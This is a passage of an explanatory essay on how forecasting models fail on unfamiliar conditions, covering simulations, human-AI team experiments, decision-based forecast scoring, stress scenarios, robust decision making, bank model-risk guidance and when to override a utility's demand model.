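The manager who uses model 2 has no reason to suspect a problem, because the stock and the catch keep matching the forecasts. Boettiger also simulated a manager who started out 99% sure of model 1 and updated that belief with new data. After one round, the manager had shifted nearly all of that belief to model 2, so learning made the results worse. With 42 candidate models, a manager who learned still did much worse than one who never updated. Minimizing regret instead of maximizing expected value doesn't avoid this problem if the manager still selects models by forecast skill alone.

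Another of Boettiger's simulations has five species, including herring and the bass and cormorants that eat them. The manager can't observe the herring and has to fix the fishing effort at the start. Using the more accurate of two models achieved 38% of the best possible result, while using the less accurate one achieved nearly all of it.

These results come from simulations, which Boettiger says can't establish how common the trap is in practice. The simulations support judging a model by the decisions it leads to. They don't show that predictable failure is valuable in itself, because the manager didn't know in advance that model 1 would overestimate growth, or by how much.

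A manager who follows model 2 keeps the stock low and so stops collecting data on larger stocks. These are the unfamiliar inputs on which the model's mistake would be easier to see. Boettiger suggests cutting the quota for a while as an experiment, but says this isn't always a good idea.

### Working with errors that people can anticipate

Model B's low cost on unfamiliar days depends on engineers knowing how it fails and acting on that knowledge. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, tested how well people learn an AI's failure patterns. They paid online workers to play a game in which objects pass along an assembly line and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. Accepting it earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if wrong. The player can instead press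 a button that gives the correct answer but earns nothing.

If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts its answer earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. A player who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents. The objects' labels were random, so players could gain only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Players scored higher when Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed a longer one, such as "red squares or small circles". They scored lower when each object had more visible features. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that matched the rule and on no others. But when Marvin failed on 85% of the matching objects and 15% of the rest, players hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a typical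 round.

The payments may explain part of that last result. A player who has learned the rule earns an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent for accepting an answer outside it, instead of 4 cents, so learning pays less. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove spam, which may have removed some honest players who couldn't find the pattern. If so, the results overstate how well people learn.

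In a second experiment, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, 2019) raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through a game of 150 objects. For some players, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players' scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. They did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when it failed.

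A player who knows the old pattern earns 3.2 cents per object. In the extreme case, where all the errors move to objects that the player trusts, average earnings fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object until the player notices, even though Marvin has become more accurate.

Ordinary retraining often makes a model fail on cases it used to get right. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 200 examples for the first model and 5,000 for the second. The second always scored better, but it got only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first had got right, depending on the task and the type of model. A model trained on 200 examples is weak, so an update from one good model to another may cause fewer of these new errors.

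Developers can reduce the number of new errors an update introduces by penalizing them in the training loss. With a penalty weight of 1, the loss counts double on every case the old model got right. Up to a point, the updated model could then keep more of the old model's correct answers without a significant loss of accuracy, but beyond that point accuracy fell. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the main version of this work, also finds that the trade-off between accuracy and keeping those answers is flexible. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve the trade-off by fitting each update to the individual user, but the average benefits of the eight versions it tested ranged from −6% to 10%.

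There is little later evidence. Han (2026), in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people got better at judging a translation system with practice, mostly by noticing surface-level signs of error, which agrees with the result that people learn simple patterns. However, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors, so the evidence for the comparison still comes largely from an artificial game.

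The players also learned by making mistakes and seeing the result at once. That works for errors that recur every week, but a utility can't learn the pattern of its model's failures at 45 °C from a single day that hot. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers find such patterns through testing and describe them to users. That could spare users from learning through their own mistakes, if the developers have tested the model in those conditions.

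### Most forecasts concern familiar cases

One objection to giving up familiar accuracy is that the utility does worse every ordinary day, while the benefit may never come. If 0.1% of days are unfamiliar, choosing model B costs an extra 0.42 per day on average. The sacrifice may also be pointless, since Miller and colleagues found that image classifiers that were more accurate on familiar images were usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too.

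However, counting unfamiliar days understates how much they contribute to the total cost. If 2% of days are unfamiliar, they cause about two thirds of model A's total cost. If 0.1% of days are unfamiliar, they cause 9% of it. The share of unfamiliar days can also rise after the utility has chosen its model, as summers get hotter.

Developers can sometimes make failures more predictable with little or no loss of accuracy on familiar inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum's agents became easier to assess and also scored higher on familiar layouts, and Bansal and colleagues could remove some new errors with almost no loss of accuracy. Developers have to choose between predictability and accuracy only after they have used up such improvements.

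### A cautious default can be the dangerous answer

A model that falls back on the average answer can lead to expensive mistakes, even though the average sounds cautious. Suppose each megawatt the utility is short costs 10 times as much as each megawatt it buys and doesn't need. On a 45 °C day, the utility plans for the average of 3,225 MW and demand is 4,300 MW. The shortage of 1,075 MW costs as much as 10,750 MW of unneeded power. If the utility had planned for 4,400 MW, it would have bought only 100 MW it didn't need.

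Likewise, anyone who takes a learned weather model's forecast of record heat at face value prepares for too mild a day.

If the fallback is bad enough, there is no reason to choose the predictable model. If each of model B's failures caused a loss of 150 instead of 20, it would be worse than model A no matter how often unfamiliar days occurred.

Sometimes the fallback can be chosen by its consequences. The utility's engineers know before the heatwave arrives that the safe assumption is high demand. In other cases, an error in either direction is dangerous. If the Bank of England had always assumed high inflation when conditions were unfamiliar, it might have raised interest rates into a recession. For users like the Bank, which have no default that is safe in every crisis, a warning may be more useful than an automatic fallback.

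Caution can also prevent learning. Boettiger's manager needs an experiment to find out that model 2 is wrong, but people often cite the precautionary principle as a reason to avoid experiments.

### Predictable but useless forecasts

A forecaster who gives a range of 0 to 10,000 MW for every day is predictable but useless. Proper scoring rules penalise such a wide range, but they don't measure how much the width matters for a particular decision.

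Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, score forecasts by what happens to someone who acts on them. Their method starts from a cost function, which gives the cost of each action for each possible outcome. The user takes the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast. A forecast is decision-calibrated if the costs it leads the user to expect match the costs the user then pays. The cost gap is the difference between the two:

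cost gap = |expected cost − observed cost|

One task is to decide whether to protect crops from frost. In a simplified version, failing to protect the crop on a frosty night means a loss of 7, and protecting it unnecessarily means a loss of 3. The full version also has intermediate losses for temperatures just above the threshold. If the forecast gives frost a 40% chance, a farmer expects to lose 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 without protection and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 with it, so she protects the crop.

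Protecting the crop is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is above 30%. If the true chance is 90%, a forecast of 60% does no harm, because the farmer protects the crop either way. But if the true chance is 35% and the forecast is 25%, she leaves the crop uncovered. A small error that crosses the threshold therefore matters more to her than a large one that doesn't.

Suppose the forecast gives a 40% chance of frost on each of 100 nights, but frost comes on only 20 of them. The farmer expects an average cost of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per night. She protects the crop unnecessarily on 80 nights, so her actual average is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is 0.6 more than she expected.

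### Weather forecasts scored by their decisions

Raeth and Ludwig compared two ensembles of 50 forecasts each for Europe in 2021. One was ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and the other came from ArchesWeatherGen, a learned model. Their CRPS values for temperature and wind were similar, but their rankings varied with the decision:

- For frost protection, the learned model had smaller cost gaps for crops that die only at low temperatures. Its advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive crops.
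- For heat protection, it did better at higher temperature thresholds, and better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe.
- For wind farms that have to promise a day ahead how much power they will deliver, it had a slightly worse CRPS for wind speed but led to slightly lower costs.

The heat result doesn't contradict the finding that learned models underestimate record heat. A fixed threshold such as 36 °C can be well within the range of the training data in southern Europe, and the study didn't test unfamiliar conditions separately. It also scored each model against a different estimate of the actual weather. The researchers devised the cost functions themselves because they found no published ones for these tasks.

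The wind task also shows that the cost gap can be small even when the resulting decision is useless. The operator can promise one of ten levels of output or shut the turbines off at a small constant cost. For forecasts many days ahead with heavy penalties for under-delivery, shutting off often had the lowest expected cost. The operator then sold no power, but the gap was exactly zero because the cost of shutting off was known in advance. Raeth and Ludwig therefore want both the gap and the observed cost to be small.

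Another reason to look at both is that they calculate the gap for each forecast separately before averaging, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. This gives even a perfect forecast a positive gap. If frost does occur on 40% of the nights in the example, the farmer pays nothing on frosty nights and 3 on the others. The gaps are 1.8 and 1.2, which average 1.44 over all nights. A smaller gap can therefore mean either better probabilities or a choice of actions whose cost hardly varies.

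A utility could apply the same approach to its own decisions, but it would have to calculate the costs on its most unusual days separately.

### When the user can adjust later

The harm from a forecast failure also depends on whether the user can change their plans. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, ask how valuable long-range accuracy is to someone who continually receives new forecasts and can keep adjusting.

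In their model, a decision-maker chooses a level X in each period, such as a firm's output. The best level, θ, changes over time and is uncertain. The loss in each period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(change in X)²

The first part is the cost of being at the wrong level, and the second is the cost of moving. Because the second part is squared, one large move costs more than several smaller moves that add up to the same change. Changing X by 10 in one step costs 50α, while two steps of 5 cost 25α in total. Early warning is useful because it allows gradual changes, although moving early means spending some time at the wrong level.

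In Millner and Heyen's model, a decision-maker receives forecasts for all future periods in every period, and the accuracy of each forecast depends on how far ahead it is. They find that short-range accuracy can be much more valuable than long-range accuracy, even if adjustment is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. This is because the decision-maker will get a better forecast for a year that is now ten years away once it is only one year away.

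For most plans, Millner's advice in AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) is to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust." Decisions that people can make only once are the exception. As the article explains, a farmer who has planted a crop can't switch to another when the weather turns out badly.

Knowing how a long-range model fails is less useful when decisions based on its forecasts can be revised. A utility that rents extra generators each summer can correct for a bad ten-year forecast as better information arrives. If it builds a power station based on that forecast, it may be stuck with the result for decades, so knowing the error's maximum size or its direction is more useful.

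But the model treats the best levels in different periods as independent, so a forecast for one year contains no information about the next. It also assumes that the decision-maker knows how accurate the forecasts are, and that this accuracy never changes. That assumption can fail in unfamiliar conditions, since a forecast for tomorrow may be much worse than usual if tomorrow is the hottest day on record. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, learned weather models were furthest behind the physics-based one on record-breaking weather at short lead times, when a utility that planned to adjust late would rely on them.

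## How can users prepare for conditions a model has not seen?

A utility can't test its demand model on a 45 °C day if none has ever been recorded in its area. But before the summer, its engineers can withhold some unusual past days from training and test the model on them, run the model on invented days more extreme than any on record, and decide what to do if its forecasts become unreliable.

### Withholding whole groups of cases

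Random test days are too easy because hot weather comes in spells. If a heatwave lasts ten days, a random fifth puts about two of them in the test set and leaves eight in the training set, so the model has already learned from nearly identical days. The engineers can make the test harder by withholding whole groups:

- They can withhold every day above 32 °C to test how the model extrapolates to hotter weather.
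- They can withhold the latest summer to see whether the relation between temperature and demand has changed.
- They can withhold one district to learn how the model might do in a district it has never covered.

When both models are fitted only to days up to 32 °C, the tree ensemble forecasts about 3,450 MW for a 35 °C day on which demand was 3,600 MW, while the straight line gets that day about right. A random split into training and test days would have hidden this difference. Researchers tested a weather model the same way, by removing strong cyclones from its training data.

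However, the test covers an extrapolation of 3 degrees, and the heatwave requires one of 10. If demand starts to climb faster at 38 °C, no selection of withheld days will show it. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the engineers try forty models and keep the one that does best on the withheld days, they have in effect fitted the model to those days.

### Inventing a heatwave

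Engineers have to invent test cases for conditions their records don't cover. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasting benchmarks should consist of such cases. Their main example is the winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021, when record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor failures caused a blackout that lasted days. Researchers usually test robustness by adding random noise or deleting random values, but these methods can't reproduce a storm in which one failure leads to another.

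They propose that each test case include a failure operator, which is an explicit rule for altering a real series, along with the rule's settings and a difficulty level. Developers would then report a model's error for each setting instead of a single average:

eval(f, Θ) = E[ loss(f(X̃), Ỹ) | Θ ]

Here f is the model, X̃ is the altered history, Ỹ is the outcome to forecast, and Θ stands for the settings. The settings should be quantities an expert would recognise, such as the length of a heatwave or the share of sensors that fail. They should also be combinable, and the difficulty should rise predictably as they increase.

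The paper mentions heatwaves and faulty sensors but reports no experiments. For the utility, a scenario could work like this. The model uses the average reading of ten weather stations. Demand rises by 70 MW for each degree above 35 °C, and four of the stations overheat and stay stuck at 35 °C. These are the resulting errors (forecast minus demand) in megawatts:

| Temperature | Demand | Straight line, all stations working | Straight line, four stations stuck | Tree ensemble, either way |
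|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 3,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 3,950 | −100 | −200 | −350 |
| 45 °C | 4,300 | −200 | −400 | −700 |

Testing stations stuck at 35 °C on a 35 °C day would reveal no problem, and testing a 45 °C day with working stations would reveal only half of the error the line makes when stations are also stuck. The stuck stations don't affect the tree ensemble, which forecasts 3,600 MW with or without them. If all ten stations got stuck, the average reading would be 35 °C, so an alarm set to ring above 35 °C would not ring.

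### Are the scenarios just guesses?

Nobody knows whether demand would rise by 70 MW per degree. With four stations stuck at 45 °C, the line's error is −200 MW if the true figure is 50 and −700 MW if it is 100. The stuck stations account for 200 MW of the error whatever the true figure is, because that part depends only on the model. The engineers can therefore measure that part by giving the model broken inputs, but the rest of their estimate depends on an assumption about how households respond to the heat.

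Zhao and colleagues reply that real disasters are too rare to fill a test set, and that an invented scenario is realistic if it preserves the structure of a real failure. This argument works well for sensors, because engineers can study how they break. It is less convincing for household demand at 45 °C, because nobody has observed the structure that the scenario should preserve.

The engineers don't know how much demand will rise per degree, but they can try many values to find the largest rise the utility could handle. If its reserves can cover a shortfall of 300 MW and all stations are working, the straight line is good enough at 45 °C as long as demand rises by no more than 80 MW per degree.

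Zhao and colleagues also answer the objection that larger models will eventually have trained on enough disasters to handle the next one. They reply that future failures can differ from all past ones, and that a good score on a past disaster might only show that the model memorised it. Invented scenarios reduce this risk for models trained on huge collections, because their particular combinations of settings are unlikely to be in the training data.

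The other objection is that developers will tune their models to the published scenarios. The proposed defence is to keep some combinations of scenarios secret. For example, benchmark designers could publish heatwave and sensor-failure scenarios separately, then test models on both at once.

### Probing a pretrained model with artificial patterns

Jander and colleagues, who tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on series that suddenly reverse direction, designed their method for use before anyone applies such a model to a real task. They compare it to laboratory tests of a drug before trials on people. It has four steps:

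1. Choose a formula that generates a pattern, such as a wave.
2. Change one setting, such as the wavelength, and keep everything else the same, including the random noise.
3. Give the series to the model and measure the same property in its forecast.
4. Repeat this for other values, and plot the property in the forecast against the property in the series.

Only one setting changes, so it must cause any change in the forecast. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 both preserved the wavelength of waves from 5 to 100 steps long. Chronos-2 also preserved steady drifts, while TimesFM-2.5 forecast drifts that were too weak. On the reversing series, TimesFM-2.5 began to fail when reversals were 25 steps apart and Chronos-2 when they were 50 apart.

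The training data may explain this pattern. Of the 23 datasets used to train Chronos-2, 11 concern energy or transport, which tend to follow daily and weekly cycles.

Some of the other results are harder to interpret. For noisy series that keep returning to zero, both models forecast nearly flat lines. The paper calls this a bias towards overestimating persistence and advises against using either model for such series. But when future movements are mostly noise, a nearly flat line is close to the best single forecast, because forecasts with the lowest squared error vary less than the outcomes.

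In another test, a series climbed to a threshold and dropped back to zero. TimesFM-2.5 failed to continue this pattern at thresholds of 50 and above. With the paper's settings, the series climbs by about 0.24 per step and takes roughly 208 steps to reach 50. The models received only 200 steps, so they would not have seen a single drop, and the failure is weak evidence about the model. Jander and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the reversals, since 200 steps contain seven of them at a spacing of 25 but only three at a spacing of 50.

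The utility could use the method with its own formula, such as one where demand on hot days jumps by 200 MW after a week of air-conditioner sales. It would then learn how many days each model takes to adjust, but it would still need real data to confirm the result.

### Can training records warn of a failure?

All these tests require someone to think of the right conditions. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) examines whether records from a model's training can show that it is about to become unreliable on unfamiliar data, without using any of that data.

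The experiment trained small image networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A coloured pixel in the corner of each training image showed which group the digit belonged to. A network could therefore learn the digits or just the pixel, and one that relied on the pixel would fail on images without it. Monin counted a network as degraded once its accuracy on images with and without the pixel differed by more than 5 percentage points and the gap persisted for at least 81 of the next 90 training steps.

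A second, much simpler model tried to predict this up to 200 steps in advance. It received nine quantities from the ordinary training process, such as the loss, the network's confidence and the size of the changes to its weights, but nothing about the clean images. The test cases were half positive and half negative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The ranges cover three sets of networks:

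| Information about the nine quantities | Correct predictions | False alarms on networks that never degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Current values only | 61–63% | 75–82% |
| Average over the last 100 steps | 70–71% | 9–13% |
| Current value, average, spread and trend over the last 100 steps | 71–74% | 3% |

Training time alone gave 50%, so the signal isn't simply that networks tend to degrade at a certain stage. Recent history mattered most for avoiding false alarms.

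This is far from a usable warning system. Even with a 3% false-alarm rate, a predictor that checks every step would raise about 350 alarms in a 12,000-step training run in which nothing goes wrong. On a different type of network, the full predictor was right only 58% of the time, while a version that used only the network's confidence and the spread of its predicted probabilities was right 65% of the time. But every network of that type in the test degraded, so the false-alarm rate for that type is unknown.

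Monin also used the clean images to decide which networks to include, and left out those that degraded too early. A developer who has clean images can measure the gap directly and doesn't need a prediction. The experiment covers only one shortcut, which always gave the right answer in training, and Monin doesn't claim that the method would work for other shifts or larger models. The method might one day show the utility that its model is starting to rely on humidity instead of temperature, but there is no reason to expect it to give a warning about 45 °C.

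### Planning for many futures

If neither tests nor training records can establish what will happen, the utility can look for a plan that works under many assumptions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, developed a method called robust decision making, which starts from a plan and searches for the conditions in which it fails. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes the method.

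Suppose the utility plans to have 4,200 MW available on the hottest day:

1. The engineers list what they don't know and choose a wide range for each item. Here, the peak temperature could be 37, 39, 41, 43 or 45 °C, and demand could rise by 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 MW for each degree above 35 °C.
2. They run the plan through all 25 combinations. It falls short in four of them.
3. They look for a simple description of the failures. All four have a temperature of at least 43 °C and a rise of at least 80 MW per degree, and no other combination does.
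4. They amend the plan to deal with those conditions. For example, they could pay factories to use 200 MW less on days forecast to exceed 42 °C. The plan then fails in only one combination, 45 °C with a rise of 100 MW per degree.
5. They decide whether the remaining risk is worth removing. If another generator costs $100 million and would prevent a $2 billion blackout, it pays for itself if the chance of that blackout is above 5%.

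The engineers use probabilities only in the last step, where they just have to agree on whether the figure is above or below 5%. They chose the 25 combinations for coverage, not likelihood, so four failures don't mean a 16% chance of failure. The method can't find a failure that depends on something nobody put on the list, such as stuck weather stations.

Groves and colleagues applied the method to the Colorado River for the US Bureau of Reclamation in *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (2013). One sign of failure was Lake Mead, the largest US reservoir, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. They simulated the existing system in thousands of futures and found that this failure was concentrated in those where the river's flow averaged below 15 million acre-feet a year and included an eight-year dry period averaging below 13 million. The average for the past century was about 15 million,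 so the system could fail without an extreme change in climate. They then tested packages of measures, such as water conservation and reuse, that would start only when warning signs appeared.

### What regulators expect

In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance on model risk that told banks to test models in "scenarios that are outside the range of ordinary expectations" and to try extreme inputs to find where a model stops working. Banks were also supposed to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, and the text is available as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

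According to the guidance, an adjustment that looks cautious may not be. Choosing an extreme point of a model's forecast distribution doesn't help if the distribution is wrong. For example, at 45 °C the 99th percentile of the straight-line model's forecast is about 4,240 MW, and a utility that bought that much power would still fall short if demand reached 4,300 MW.

In April 2026, the agencies replaced this text with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance is shorter and less demanding. It lists tests on later time periods among the options but doesn't mention extreme inputs. The agencies consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

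The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover forecasts that a bank gets from a language model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of these systems. By June, examiners were asking banks about human oversight, "kill switches" and plans for failures, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

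A separate OCC framework for examiners followed on November 4, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). It covers ways to suspend an AI system or reverse its actions, but adds no new requirements. It also has sections on testing, performance monitoring and operational resilience (OCC, 2026).

Supervisors also run scenario tests themselves. Every year, the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, usually with US unemployment rising to about 10%, and estimates how much large banks would lose. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. These scenarios are guesses too. In the main one published in February 2023, short-term interest rates fell to near zero. A month later, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had reduced the value of its bonds. The bank wasn't part of that year's test, but the main scenario would not have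 exposed its problem even if it had been. The models that estimate losses are also fitted to past data, so they may have to extrapolate in a severe scenario.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this, but doesn't prescribe a test on unfamiliar inputs. An amendment postponed the requirement from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. A demand forecast would count as high-risk only if it served as a safety component of the electricity supply.

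### When to stop using the forecast

Whatever the law requires, the utility has to decide who will do what when the forecast becomes doubtful. This is easier to agree on in spring than during a heatwave. The plan needs at least two triggers, because the model can fail in two ways.

The first trigger is based on the inputs. If the forecast temperature is above 35 °C, or if several weather stations report exactly the same value for hours, the engineers switch from the model to the fallback. For a 45 °C day, that could mean buying enough power to meet demand of 4,400 MW, the top of the range calculated earlier from the limits on the slope.

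The second trigger is based on the model's errors, because a regime change can leave the inputs looking normal. Suppose the daily errors have a standard deviation of 60 MW, and the engineers raise an alarm when the average of the last five is more than 75 MW in either direction. If the errors are independent, chance alone will set off the alarm on about one day in 200, or roughly once every two summers. If new air conditioners add 200 MW to each hot day, the average passes 75 MW after about two such days. The trigger can't prevent the first miss, so it is most useful when a change lasts.

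The utility also needs a rule for when to switch back to the model. One option is to wait until the engineers have refitted it and checked its forecasts for days since the change.

### Who may override the model, and does it help?

An override replaces the model's forecast with a person's judgement. The 2011 guidance told banks to record the reasons for overrides and track how well they performed, but the 2026 version omits this advice. If overrides consistently improve the forecasts, the model probably needs rebuilding. The FDIC text also warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A manager whose bonus depends on low power costs may accept a forecast that is too low, so the utility should give someone else the authority to override it.

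The best-known evidence on overriding a model's forecasts comes from sales forecasting. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose staff could adjust a computer's figures. At three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales.

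This may be because people make large changes when they have information that isn't in the model's data, such as a coming promotion, and small ones out of habit. If so, the utility could set a minimum size for overrides, require a written reason for each one, and keep the model's original forecast to compare with the changed one later.

These were mostly ordinary business conditions, though, and the evidence from new conditions is less encouraging. Human forecasters and an ensemble of models both overestimated Britain's COVID-19 peak in July 2021. An engineer who knows that a factory will close tomorrow has good reason to override the demand model. But on the first 45 °C day, neither the engineer's experience nor the model's training data includes such heat.
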